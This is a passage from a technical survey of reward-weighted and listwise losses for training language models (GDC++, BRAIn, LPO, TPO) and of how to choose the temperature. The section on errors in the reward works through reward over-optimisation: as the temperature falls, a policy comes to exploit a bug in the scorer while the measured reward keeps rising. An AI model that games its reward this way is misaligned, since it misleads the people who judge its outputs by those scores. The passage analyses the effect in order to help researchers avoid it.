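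(1/K) Σ_i [ exp(r_i/β) − Z(x) t_i ] ∇log π_θ(y_i|x)

Z(x) does not depend on θ, so the program can keep refining its estimate with samples from throughout training. Korbak and colleagues tested the baseline by steering the topic, sentiment and gender balance of generated text. They found that it helped models satisfy the constraints, made training with small batches more stable and reduced the number of samples needed. Later papers call the method GDC++.

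Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024) argued in *BRAIN* that distribution-matching methods had not become popular for training from human feedback because their gradients were still too noisy. Their method, BRAIn, targets the posterior distribution of responses given that they are good. If the probability that a response is good is proportional to exp(r/β), as the Bradley–Terry model implies, this posterior is the reward-tilted target.

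BRAIn's new element is that it estimates the baseline from the same K samples and normalises it in the same way as the weights:

Σ_i ( w_i − q_i ) ∇log π_θ(y_i|x), with q_i = t_i / Σ_j t_j

The table shows how the two methods differ on the problem that the model solves one time in ten. It gives the coefficients at the start of training, when every t_i is 1, for K = 4 and β = 0.25. The GDC++ coefficients are divided by Z(x) to put both methods on the same scale.

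| Group | Response | GDC++ | BRAIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success, three failures | Success | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| One success, three failures | Each failure | −0.21 | −0.23 |
| Four failures | Each failure | −0.21 | 0 |

GDC++'s coefficients sum to 1.26 in the first group and −0.84 in the second. They sum to zero only on average, so the probability of the group as a whole rises after a lucky draw and falls after an unlucky one. The difference between the two methods grows as training continues. When a response's log-likelihood has risen by 10, its t is 22,000 and the GDC++ baseline subtracts a multiple of that number, whereas q_i never exceeds 1.

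BRAIn uses two self-normalised estimates, and both are biased. But Pandey and colleagues prove that the update is an unbiased gradient of a well-defined loss, the average of KL(w, q) over groups. This loss is zero only when the policy equals the target, which is where training should stop and where the two biases cancel. If the two distributions differ, the target gives some response a higher probability than the policy does and another response a lower one. A group made of those two responses has w ≠ q and therefore a positive loss.

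Pandey and colleagues trained a summarisation model and a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model with groups of 32 responses, refreshing the sampling policy after every 250 updates. Their ablation compares versions of the method by how often the training reward model scored the output above a reference answer:

| Baseline | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised (BRAIn) | 95.2% | 95.4% |
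| Not normalised | 61.4% | 59.1% |
| None | 61.1% | 58.3% |

Subtracting a baseline added less than one point without normalisation over the group and more than 30 points with it. The judge is the reward that training maximised, so the size of this gap is weak evidence of quality.

A second experiment on the dialogue task also used an independent judge, the language model Mixtral-8x7B. It started from DPO on 16 pairs of the same 32 responses and changed one component at a time. DPO won 67 per cent of Mixtral's comparisons with the reference. Soft labels raised this to 69 per cent, comparing all 32 responses at once raised it to 74 per cent, and refreshing the sampling policy added only half a percentage point. Most of BRAIn's advantage over DPO therefore came from comparing more responses at once, although in a separate test the benefit of larger groups levelled off at eight responses.

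### Matching the rewards on fresh samples

In 2026, two methods brought this kind of loss to the online training of reasoning models, where GRPO is the usual choice. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (LPO; Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits the same two distributions to each other as BRAIn does, the softmax of r/β and the softmax of the scores s_i = log(π_θ(y_i|x)/π_0(y_i|x)). InfoNCA's loss has the same form. However, LPO always uses the latest copy of the model as π_0 and has no penalty for moving away from an earlier one.

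The gradient takes three lines. The loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ_i w_i log q_i, with log q_i = s_i − log Σ_j exp(s_j)

Since π_0 is frozen, the gradient of s_i is ∇log π_θ(y_i|x), and differentiating the second expression gives

∇log q_i = ∇log π_θ(y_i|x) − Σ_j q_j ∇log π_θ(y_j|x)

Multiplying by −w_i and summing over i leaves the last sum unchanged, because the weights add up to one. Collecting terms gives

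∇L = Σ_i ( q_i − w_i ) ∇log π_θ(y_i|x)

Gradient descent therefore gives response i the coefficient w_i − q_i, as in InfoNCA and BRAIn. Both w_i and q_i lie between 0 and 1, so no coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the absolute values in a group add up to at most 2. The coefficients sum to zero, and each is zero once π_θ is proportional to π_0 exp(r/β).

A plain weighted log-likelihood, which Qu and colleagues call *pointwise* fitting, also has a gradient that averages to zero at its optimum. But its coefficients stay at w_i however far the model has moved, so each group keeps pulling the model towards its own samples, whereas in *listwise* fitting that pull disappears at the optimum.

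LPO also has a reverse-KL version, which minimises KL(q, w). If d_i = s_i − r_i/β and d̄ is the average of d weighted by q, the coefficient of response i in gradient descent is −q_i(d_i − d̄). At the first step, every s_i is zero and every q_i is 1/K, so the coefficient is exactly (r_i − r̄)/(Kβ). The policy gradient with a mean baseline is therefore the first step of a reverse-KL fit at any temperature β, but it matches the first step of a forward-KL fit only when β is large.

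These losses fix only the ratios between response probabilities within a group, so in principle the likelihood of good responses can fall, as in DPO. Fresh sampling limits the damage because a bad response outside the group that gains probability soon appears in a later group, gets a low reward and loses probability again.

### Experiments with Listwise Policy Optimization

Qu and colleagues compared LPO with three policy-gradient methods: GRPO, MaxRL and Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. In each comparison, LPO took its temperature from the other method. They compared LPO with each method on five combinations of task and model, for 15 comparisons in total: an arithmetic game, mathematics at two model sizes, programming, and geometry with diagrams. All runs used groups of eight responses.

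In the training curves, forward-KL LPO had the higher pass@1 in 13 of the 15 comparisons and the higher pass@k in all 15. Reverse-KL LPO had the higher pass@1 in 13 and the higher pass@k in 11. The final mathematics scores favour LPO less consistently. Each cell gives pass@1 and pass@k, averaged over benchmarks.

| Model | Competing method | Competitor | LPO, forward KL | LPO, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
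| Qwen3-1.7B | GRPO | 32.5 / 42.1 | 35.3 / 46.1 | 35.0 / 42.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Dr. GRPO | 32.2 / 42.2 | 33.4 / 42.5 | 32.9 / 43.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MaxRL | 32.4 / 42.8 | 35.0 / 45.6 | 33.6 / 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 47.6 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 58.3 | 48.7 / 56.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dr. GRPO | 49.1 / 60.4 | 49.5 / 59.4 | 47.7 / 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | MaxRL | 48.6 / 58.2 | 50.5 / 63.1 | 50.6 / 60.3 |

The forward-KL version of LPO scored two to three points higher than GRPO and MaxRL on pass@1 and three to five points higher on pass@k. It differed from Dr. GRPO by about a point or less, and Dr. GRPO had the higher pass@k on the 8B model. In a larger run with a 14B model, forward-KL LPO took 70 steps to reach the best score that GRPO achieved in 200.

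To test the listwise part separately, Qu and colleagues kept the reward softmax but fitted it pointwise, with coefficients w_i. Performance on mathematics dropped sharply, to well below GRPO's. They attribute this to the lack of competition between responses. However, the pointwise version lacks both the constant 1/K and the correction from q_i as the model changes. A run with coefficients w_i − 1/K would have separated their effects, and RS-GRPO's results suggest that the constant accounts for much of the difference.

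The set-up supports the same conclusion, because the program made only two gradient updates per batch of samples, which gave q_i little opportunity to move away from 1/K. When Qu and colleagues reduced this to one update, the curves of reverse-KL LPO and GRPO nearly coincided, as expected from the algebra. The forward-KL version still learned faster at the start and ended with a higher pass@k, so its advantage does not depend on reusing samples.

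A likelier source is the weight that each method gives to hard prompts. Taking GRPO's temperature does not make the two updates equal, because GRPO uses the rewards linearly and LPO exponentiates them. With pass-or-fail rewards and K = 8, the coefficients of the successful responses add up to the following at the first step:

| Successes in the group | GRPO | LPO, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
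| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

LPO gives a group with one success five times as much weight as a group with seven. This kind of emphasis on groups with few successes raised pass@k in the experiments with MaxRL and RS-GRPO.

### Fitting probabilities instead of ratios

Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, makes a different choice of score. Target Policy Optimization (TPO) takes the softmax of log π_θ itself, which gives each response its share of the group's total probability:

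m_i = π_θ(y_i|x) / Σ_j π_θ(y_j|x)

The sampling policy goes into the target instead:

a_i = π_0(y_i|x) exp(u_i) / Σ_j π_0(y_j|x) exp(u_j)

where u_i is the reward after standardisation within the group, in place of r_i/β. The loss is again a cross-entropy, and response i has the coefficient a_i − m_i, which is bounded and sums to zero over the group.

With the same rewards and temperature, TPO and LPO have the same fixed point. The shares match the target when log π_θ(y_i|x) equals log π_0(y_i|x) + u_i plus a constant shared by the whole group. Subtracting log π_0(y_i|x) from both sides gives LPO's condition.

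The two methods weight the samples differently before they get there. At the first step, LPO's coefficient is w_i − 1/K. TPO's is

m_i ( exp(u_i) / Σ_j m_j exp(u_j) − 1 )

so the size of the push on a response is proportional to its share of the group's probability. If the group lists every possible answer once, as in a multiple-choice question, this is the right factor. If the group is a random sample, likely responses already turn up more often, and the factor m_i counts their probability a second time.

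Because TPO's scores do not subtract log π_0, the target needs π_0 as an anchor. Without it, the loss would push equally rewarded responses towards equal probability, even when every response in the group had failed. Kaddour tested this on small transformers that had to reverse a sequence of ten binary tokens and were rewarded only for a perfect answer. TPO's final error was 7.4 per cent with the anchor and above 99 per cent without it.

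Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization*, leave out the anchor when they train image generators and robot policies because they want equally good images or movements to stay equally likely. Their program skips groups in which all the rewards are the same, which may be why leaving out the anchor did no harm. On robot tasks held out from training, their policies' average success rate was 8 percentage points higher than that of the strongest reward-maximising baselines.

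### Long responses

The factor m_i becomes a serious problem when responses are long. Suppose every token has a probability of one half. A 120-token program is then about a million times less likely than a 100-token one, so its share of the group is about one millionth.

The next table shows the results of both methods on the four programs at β = 0.25, with r_i/β in place of u_i to keep the rewards the same. In the middle column, the two failing programs have 100 tokens each, the half-correct one has 105 and the correct one has 110. In the last column, the half-correct and correct programs have 150 and 200 tokens.

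| Reward | LPO | TPO, up to 10 extra tokens | TPO, up to 100 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0 | −0.23 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 0 | −0.23 | −0.05 | 0.00 |

With a few extra tokens, TPO pushes the half-correct program up more than the correct one. With 100 extra tokens, the failing programs hold practically all of the probability both before and after tilting, so the model learns practically nothing from the group. LPO's scores start at zero regardless of response length, because LPO compares each response only with itself under π_0.

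The effect appears even in very short texts. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) trains a language model to choose a set of genomic tools, where each possible choice is a string of 5 to 13 tokens. The paper reports that a softmax over the summed log-probabilities favours the shortest string, which means using no tools. It corrects this by averaging the log-probability over the tokens.

Averaging has a price of its own. If T_i is the number of tokens and the score is s_i/T_i, the losses reach their minimum at

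log( π_θ(y_i|x) / π_0(y_i|x) ) = T_i ( r_i/β + C )

for some constant C. Two equally good programs of 100 and 200 tokens then change by different factors. If the bracket is 0.01, the first becomes 2.7 times as likely and the second 7.4 times. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) makes the same point about importance weights, noting that normalising them by length generally changes the target.

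Both BRAIn and LPO use averaged log-probabilities in their experiments, so their guarantees about the reward-tilted target do not strictly apply to those runs. Averaging also weakens the self-correction. LPO stops pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by more than 20 per cent. If every token stayed within that limit, q_i in a group of eight would stay between 0.09 and 0.18, whereas a lone success at GRPO's temperature has a target w_i of 0.75. With summed scores, a 1,000-token response would reach that target after an average change of only 0.3 per cent per token.

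Kaddour describes TPO's score as the usual sum over tokens. In most of the experiments, the sequences had ten tokens or fewer and their log-probabilities started out close together. TPO also learned well on real language models, where the sums should differ far more, so the differences may have been smaller than in the example above, or the program may have rescaled them. The code Kaddour released covers bandits, MNIST digits and small transformers, but not the language-model runs, so it does not show whether either explanation is right.

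### Experiments with Target Policy Optimization

The small transformers give the clearest evidence for coefficients that vanish at the target, because the program made four passes over each batch of samples in these experiments. The table shows the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake, for groups of eight responses and 20 random seeds.

| Sequence length | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
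| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO without the penalty | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |

Policy-gradient coefficients do not shrink as the model fits a batch, so repeated passes can change the model too much. A version of TPO that kept the standardised rewards but used them as fixed policy-gradient weights ended with an error above 99 per cent at length 10. In another test, at length 8 with groups of 32, Kaddour varied the number of passes from 1 to 16. TPO's error stayed below 2.3 per cent, while GRPO's was 4.3 per cent with one pass, 37.6 per cent with two and 1.1 per cent with sixteen.

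Groups without a success also have a different effect after the first pass. At the start, about 90 per cent of the groups contained only failures. Their rewards are equal, so their target is π_0 and they have no effect on the first update. Once other groups have moved the model, these groups pull it back towards π_0. This seems useful, since removing such groups from GRPO, whose KL penalty had a similar effect, raised its error from 6.3 to 29.7 per cent.

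Kaddour then compared TPO with GRPO on two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 16 responses per prompt. On GSM8K, TPO learned faster, reaching 50 per cent accuracy about 10 steps earlier with the Qwen model, but both methods ended at about 85 to 87 per cent. On a graph-colouring puzzle, TPO reached a score of about 0.96 with the Qwen model, while GRPO stayed near zero for 300 steps. With the DeepSeek model, TPO scored 0.96 and GRPO 0.81. These are scores on training problems.

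The graph-colouring result may exaggerate GRPO's weakness. Kaddour added a KL penalty to both methods on GSM8K but not on the puzzles, and GRPO without this penalty had also collapsed on the small transformers. The learning rate was ten times the one Qu and colleagues used for GRPO. A tuned GRPO might have learned the puzzle, although TPO's success without a penalty is still a practical advantage. Kaddour leaves models of 7 billion parameters or more to future work. Qu and colleagues describe TPO's loss as very similar to theirs but did not test it, so there is no direct comparison of the two scores on long responses.

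### Credit for unfinished responses

Like reward-weighted regression, LPO gives every step of a response the same credit. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, apply the listwise loss to the beginnings of responses instead. The target multiplies a beginning's probability under π_0 by a factor proportional to the average of exp(r/β) over its possible continuations. Their program cuts the K responses at a random step and computes s_i from the parts before the cut, but it still takes the weights from the finished responses. Z(x) cancels within the group, and the method doesn't need a second network to predict the final reward.

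Choi and colleagues prove that this recovers the right target when the weights are exp(r_i/β), but in practice they use the self-normalised w_i for stability. This doesn't change the optimum for complete responses, as in InfoNCA, but it shifts the optimum for beginnings, because the same beginning can lead to different rewards. Suppose that one beginning never leads to a correct answer and another does half the time, with β = 0.25. The target should raise the second 27.8 times as much as the first. With self-normalised weights and groups of two, the loss is lowest when the second is raised only 2.9 times as much, though the error shrinks as the group grows.

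## Choosing the temperature

All the weights, targets and losses described so far depend on β, and a program can turn the same rewards into almost any set of weights by changing it. Two responses in a group have weights in the ratio

w_i / w_j = exp( (r_i − r_j)/β )

so β matters only relative to differences in reward. Multiplying every reward and β by ten changes nothing, and a temperature of 0.1 is neither high nor low until one knows how widely the rewards spread.

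### From equal weights to the best sample

When β is much larger than the reward differences, every ratio is close to 1 and every weight is close to 1/K. The model is then trained to imitate π_0's samples regardless of their rewards, and if it starts at π_0, it learns nothing on average. As β approaches zero, the ratio of any response's weight to that of a better one also approaches zero, so the best response ends up with all the weight, or shares it equally with any that tie. Qu and colleagues prove both limits for the target in LPO. The table shows how the weights of the four programs change between these limits.

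| β | Passes both tests | Passes one | Each failing program | Effective sample size | Weighted average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 3.99 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 3.35 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 | 1.01 | 0.997 |

As β falls, the half-correct program gains weight at first and then loses it. A response's weight grows only while its reward is above the weighted average, which passes 0.5 at β = 1.44.

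With a weighted log-likelihood, lowering β stops helping once the best response has nearly all the weight. No weight exceeds 1, and a response appears on average Kπ_0(y|x) times in a group of K, so one round of training can make it at most K times as likely. For the problem that the model solves one time in ten, lowering β from 0.25 to zero raises the target's success rate from 0.86 to 1, but in groups of four the expected weight on successes rises only from 0.33 to 0.34. InfoNCA and LPO do not have this limit, because they fit the ratios between responses.

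An entropy bonus, which many reinforcement learning programs add to keep responses varied, has the same effect as a higher temperature. On fresh samples, LPO's target maximises the weighted reward minus β times the KL divergence from equal weights, and that divergence is log K minus the entropy of the weights. Qu and colleagues point out that adding a bonus of γ times the entropy raises the temperature from β to β + γ.

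### Distance, noise and errors in the reward

The temperature sets how far the target lies from π_0, how noisy the estimate of it is, and how strongly mistakes in the reward affect training. If π_0's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the first two have simple formulas. Weighting by exp(r/β) keeps the reward distribution normal with the same standard deviation and raises its mean by σ²/β. The KL divergence from the target to π_0 is σ²/(2β²), and ρ, the factor by which weighting divides the effective sample size of a large group, is exp(σ²/β²).

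| β, in standard deviations | Rise in average reward, in standard deviations | KL to π_0 | exp(KL) | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 | 3,000 | 8.9 million |

Halving β doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the divergence, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence. At β = 0.25 standard deviations of the reward, a sample from π_0 reaches the target's average reward about once in 32,000 attempts. The best of 16 normally distributed rewards is on average only 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so when β is below about 0.57 standard deviations, a typical group of 16 contains no response that reaches the target's average reward.

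The exponential also applies to errors in the reward. If the scorer overrates a response by 0.1, the response's weight relative to the others grows by a factor of 1.1 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 0.1. Ordinary noise is still fairly harmless. Suppose the measured reward is the true quality plus an independent normal error whose standard deviation is half that of the quality. At any temperature, the target then raises average quality four times as much as average error. One fifth of the apparent gain is therefore error, but quality still improves as β falls.

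Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 30 per cent of π_0's responses are good and receive a reward of 1, while bad ones receive 0. One response in 10,000 is worthless but triggers a bug in the scorer and receives 2.

| β | Average measured reward | Good responses | Responses that exploit the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 54% | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 76% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 94% | 1.7% |
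| 0.1 | 1.88 | 12% | 88% |

The measured reward rises with each row of the table, while the share of good responses rises and then falls sharply. This is reward over-optimisation, and the measured rewards in the first three rows give no sign of it.

Small groups only delay the problem. Only 0.16 per cent of groups of 16 contain a response that exploits the bug, so one round at β = 0.1 cannot raise the share of such responses above 0.16 per cent. But with fresh samples each round, the share reaches about 2.5 per cent after two rounds, 34 per cent after three and over 99 per cent after four. This is consistent with what Guo and colleagues observed, that long training leads policies to exploit neural reward models.

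### One sharp round or several mild ones

As explained earlier, t exact rounds at temperature β give the same distribution as one round at β/t, but they can need a very different number of samples. For normally distributed rewards with variance σ², one round at β/t needs about exp(t²σ²/(2β²)) samples per prompt, whereas t rounds at β need about t exp(σ²/(2β²)) in total.

In the earlier example of a 100-token response whose reward is the number of As, going from an average of 50 As to 70 in one round takes about 3,700 samples by the criterion of Chatterjee and Diaconis. Making the same change in four rounds, each at four times the temperature, takes about two samples per round, because each round favours responses that are already common. The first round favours responses with about 55 As, which are common under π_0. The second starts from a model that averages 55, for which 60 is common.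 The standard deviation of the number of As falls only from 5 to 4.6 over the four rounds, so responses with about five more As than average remain common throughout.

These sample sizes are the minimum for seeing typical responses from the target. Each round still needs enough prompts to average out the noise, and any error in fitting one round carries over to the next.

The advantage of using several gentle rounds disappears when the reward is binary. For the problem that the model solves one time in ten, four rounds at β = 1 and one round at β = 0.25 have the same target success rate of 0.86. If each round fits its expected weights exactly, four rounds with groups of four raise the success rate from 0.10 to 0.18, 0.30, 0.46 and then 0.64. The single round at β = 0.25 reaches 0.70 with the same number of samples, in one group of 16. The intermediate rounds don't help because there are no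 partial successes to build on. If the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, both methods end at just over 1 per cent, far below the target of 5 per cent.

Mild rounds also help when the reward may be wrong. The model passes through all the intermediate distributions, so an engineer can check its responses between rounds and stop before it reaches a distribution like the one in the last row of the table above.

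### Rules for setting β

Peters and Schaal let their algorithm choose the temperature. Their r is a positive quantity to minimise, so call it a cost, c. The transformed reward is τ exp(−τc), where τ is the inverse temperature 1/β. After the E-step has fixed the weights w_i, the part of the bound that depends on τ is

Σ_i w_i log( τ exp(−τc_i) ) = log τ − τ Σ_i w_i c_i

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/τ = Σ_i w_i c_i, so the new temperature, 1/τ, is the weighted average cost. The factor τ in front of the exponential is essential because without it the bound would be highest at τ = 0, where all the weights are equal.

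The temperature falls as the policy improves and costs shrink, which keeps the weights selective. In a toy problem with one state variable and one action, Peters and Schaal found that adapting the temperature made learning about four times faster and helped avoid local minima. On the robot arms, each local controller had its own temperature.

The rule depends on where zero is on the cost scale. If the cost of each of the four programs is the share of tests it fails, starting from β = 1 and applying the rule repeatedly to the same group gives 0.44, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.001, so nearly all the weight soon goes to the perfect program. If every cost were higher by 1, the temperature could never fall below 1, even though the programs would be the same.

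Relative entropy policy search instead fixes a budget ε for the KL divergence and lets the temperature follow. For one prompt, the problem is to maximise the expected reward subject to KL(π, π_0) ≤ ε. With β as the Lagrange multiplier, the best policy for a given β is the reward-tilted target, and substituting it leaves the dual function

g(β) = βε + β log Z(x), with derivative ε − KL(π_β, π_0)

This function is convex, and its minimum is at the temperature where the target uses the budget exactly. An implementation can replace Z(x) with the group's average of exp(r/β) and search over β alone. For the four programs, a budget of 0.5 gives β = 0.39.

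The bound in that method and in the derivation by Peng and colleagues applies to the average divergence over all states, so all states share one temperature, and those with larger differences in reward use more of the divergence budget. Peng and colleagues derive β from the bound but then hold it constant, because they found that this also worked. With a constant β, updates get smaller as training converges, because the policy's returns become more alike and the divergence in each round, σ²/(2β²), shrinks with σ. Setting a divergence budget for each round prevents this decrease, even when little is left to gain.

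Setting a target for the effective sample size controls the noise directly, and sequential Monte Carlo methods often choose their temperatures this way. The effective sample size never rises as β falls, so bisection can find the temperature. For the four programs, an effective sample size of 2 requires β = 0.42, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.06. Some targets are impossible. If three of the four programs had passed both tests, those three would have equal weights at any temperature, and the effective sample size could not fall below 3.

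### Standardised rewards

Many programs standardise the rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ_G, then apply the softmax without choosing β. Subtracting the mean has no effect on the weights. Dividing by σ_G makes them proportional to exp(r/σ_G), so σ_G is the temperature.

Qu and colleagues use this to classify existing methods by the temperature their advantages imply. GRPO's temperature is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is √(m(1−m)) when rewards are pass-or-fail and a share m of the outputs succeed. MaxRL's is the group's mean reward, which is m in the same case, and Dr. GRPO's is always 1. For groups of eight, the table compares these temperatures with those set by a KL budget and by a target effective sample size, both applied to each prompt separately. Each cell gives the temperature and then the weight that the successes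 gain over equal weighting.

| Rule | 1 success | 4 successes | 7 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, β = 1 | 1; 0.15 | 1; 0.23 | 1; 0.08 |
| KL budget of 0.5 | 0.47; 0.42 | 0.34; 0.45 | 0; 0.12 |
| Effective sample size of 4 | 0.57; 0.33 | 0; 0.50 | 0; 0.12 |
| Group's standard deviation | 0.33; 0.62 | 0.50; 0.38 | 0.33; 0.12 |
| Group's mean reward | 0.12; 0.87 | 0.50; 0.38 | 0.88; 0.08 |

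The mean-reward rule produces the sharpest weights on hard prompts and the mildest on easy ones, which Qu and colleagues describe as an implicit curriculum. Basing the temperature on the standard deviation makes it equally low for very hard and very easy prompts. Fixing the KL budget or the effective sample size sends the temperature to zero on easy prompts, because even the sharpest weights cannot reach the chosen value. This does little harm with pass-or-fail rewards, since seven successes out of eight can gain at most 0.12 in combined weight. With graded rewards, a temperature of zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring response, even if it was only slightly better than the others.

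Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation only changes the size of GRPO's update for a prompt, because GRPO's coefficients are linear in the reward. LPO and TPO exponentiate the standardised reward, so the division also changes the relative weights of the responses.

Kaddour explains why rewards should be standardised using two sets of rewards, (1, 0, −1) and (100, 0, −100), which rank three responses in the same order. At β = 1, the first set gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while the second gives almost all the weight to the best response. After standardisation, both sets give 0.72, 0.21 and 0.06, so the same β works for tasks with very different reward scales.

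Standardising the rewards also magnifies differences too small to matter. Kaddour's example is a group in which one response scores 0.001 and the rest score 0. In a group of eight, exponentiating the raw rewards at β = 1 would give that response a weight of 0.125, the same as the others to three decimal places. Standardisation raises its weight to 0.75, the same as if it had scored 1. If eight equally good answers differ in score only because of noise in the reward model, the update still favours the highest-scoring ones.

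This could happen with the reward in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*. A correct and properly formatted answer earns between 2 and 3 points, with more for shorter answers. Suppose all eight answers to a question are correct, one with 200 tokens and seven with 300. The shorter answer earns 2.98 and the others earn 2.95 each. The program standardises these rewards and divides them by a further temperature, apparently 0.5, which gives the shorter answer 98 per cent of the weight.

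Standardisation also makes the effective temperature depend on the group size. If only one of K responses succeeds, its standardised reward exceeds the others' by K/√(K−1). The success then has 10 times the weight of each failure in a group of four, 62 times in a group of 16 and about 3,200 times in a group of 64. On sequences of eight tokens, Kaddour found that TPO's error fell from 8.9 per cent with groups of four to 5.1 per cent with groups of 16 and 0.36 per cent with groups of 64. Larger groups are also more likely to contain a success, and Kaddour notes that the experiment does not separate the two effects.

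A compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the centred rewards over the whole batch, as a variant of the REINFORCE++ algorithm does. All prompts in the batch then share one temperature, which still adapts to the scale of the task's rewards. If the batch's standard deviation is 0.3, a reward lead of 0.001 increases a response's weight by only 0.3 per cent.

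### Temperature sweeps

Kaddour varied the temperature that divides TPO's standardised rewards on the task of reversing ten binary tokens, with eight responses per group and ten random seeds. The last column, which is not from the experiment, shows how much more weight the correct responses get than under equal weighting when half of a group is correct.

| Temperature | Steps to 1% error | Final error | Weight gained by correct half |
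|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 72 | 1.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 0.0% | 0.48 |
| 1 (default) | 96 | 0.7% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 141 | 1.0% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 260 | 0.8% | 0.12 |

The temperature had little effect on the final error but changed the training speed almost fourfold. Multiplying the second column by the last gives between 32 and 37 in every row, which suggests that the temperature mainly set how far each batch moved the model. The task presumably rewarded each correct token, because TPO's final error at the default temperature was 7.4 per cent when only perfect answers earned a reward. The temperature may affect the final error more under such sparse rewards, where few groups contain a success and a low temperature makes training depend heavily on them.

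Chen and colleagues tested InfoNCA and NCA with five values of β from 0.01 to 3.33, combined with eight values of λ from 0.0003 to 1. If the ratings enter on their original scale of 0 to 10, a one-point lead multiplies a response's weight by e^100 when β is 0.01 but by only 1.35 when β is 3.33. Even so, MT-Bench scores depended less on β than on λ, and NCA was less sensitive to both than InfoNCA. The comparison is slightly biased towards this result because λ varied over a range ten times as wide. It still suggests that, for a single pass over a fixed dataset, the exact labels matter less than how far the model has to move to match them.

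Neither sweep could reveal the over-optimisation described above. The token task has an exact reward, with no errors to exploit. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 supplied both the training ratings and the benchmark scores, so a bias in its judgement would raise both. A suitable test would vary β with an imperfect reward model and measure quality independently of that model.

Jiang and colleagues settled on a moderate β of 0.5 for RS-GRPO on reasoning tasks. Qu and colleagues compared the standard deviation, the mean reward and a constant of 1 as temperatures, and found that the best choice depended heavily on the task.

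Qu and colleagues did not tune the temperature, so that each comparison with a policy-gradient method would differ only in the loss. Their results therefore do not show which temperature works best for LPO. Qu and colleagues suggest lowering the temperature gradually as the policy improves, but leave this to future work.

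## Training on fixed or outdated samples

In large training runs, models are often trained on responses that an older copy of the model generated, because one program generates text while another updates the parameters. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) add in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same response even when their parameters are identical, because they do the arithmetic differently. Some methods generate all their data once, before training starts.

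### No ratio between new and old probabilities

A policy gradient requires samples from the current model. When the samples come from an older model, most programs multiply each term by the ratio of new to old probability. These ratios can become very large over a long response. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 per cent more likely, their ratios multiply to about 21,000. Ritter and colleagues list the usual fixes, which include clipping the ratios, deleting tokens with extreme ratios and discarding whole responses.

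A weighted log-likelihood needs no such ratio. Its target is proportional to π_0(y|x) exp(r/β), where π_0 is the older model. Since the samples already come from π_0, the weights only have to supply the exponential. However, this target is an improvement on the older model, so if the current model has already moved past it, the update pulls the current model back.

The weights must include the ratio again when the target has a base other than the sampling policy, such as the original model. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that training then reaches the target only if the weights include the original model's probability divided by the sampling policy's.

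### Collapse onto the stored responses

Each group of fresh samples pulls the model in a slightly different direction and the pulls average out, but a fixed set repeats the same pulls and moves the model towards the perfect fit described earlier, in which stored response i has probability w_i and all other responses have probability zero. Suppose that π_0 chooses among 2^100 equally likely programs and training uses the four programs from the running example. A perfectly fitted model would write only those four. Shared parameters slow this collapse, but Sakhi and colleagues warn that sharp exponential weights speed it up, because they concentrate the fit on even fewer responses.

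Shu and colleagues calculate the least that such a model can lose. By the identity J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π_β), a policy falls short of the best possible J by β KL(π, π_β). Let S be the set of stored responses and π_β(S) the target's total probability on them. Among policies that write only responses in S, the closest to the target is the target itself, restricted to S and divided by π_β(S). It exceeds the target by the same factor on every response in S, so its shortfall is

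β log( 1 / π_β(S) )

Suppose the stored responses include no success on the problem that the model solves one time in ten, and β = 0.25. Even if they included every failure that π_0 could generate, π_β(S) would be only 0.14 and the shortfall would be 0.49. The resulting policy would have a J of −0.03, compared with 0.10 for the model before training.

The formula gives far larger losses for long texts. The four programs out of 2^100 hold so little of the target's probability that the shortfall is about 68β, or 17 at β = 0.25, although rewards only run from 0 to 1. This is the shortfall for a network that memorises the four texts word for word. The bound doesn't apply to a network that learns what correct programs have in common, because that network can also write new ones.

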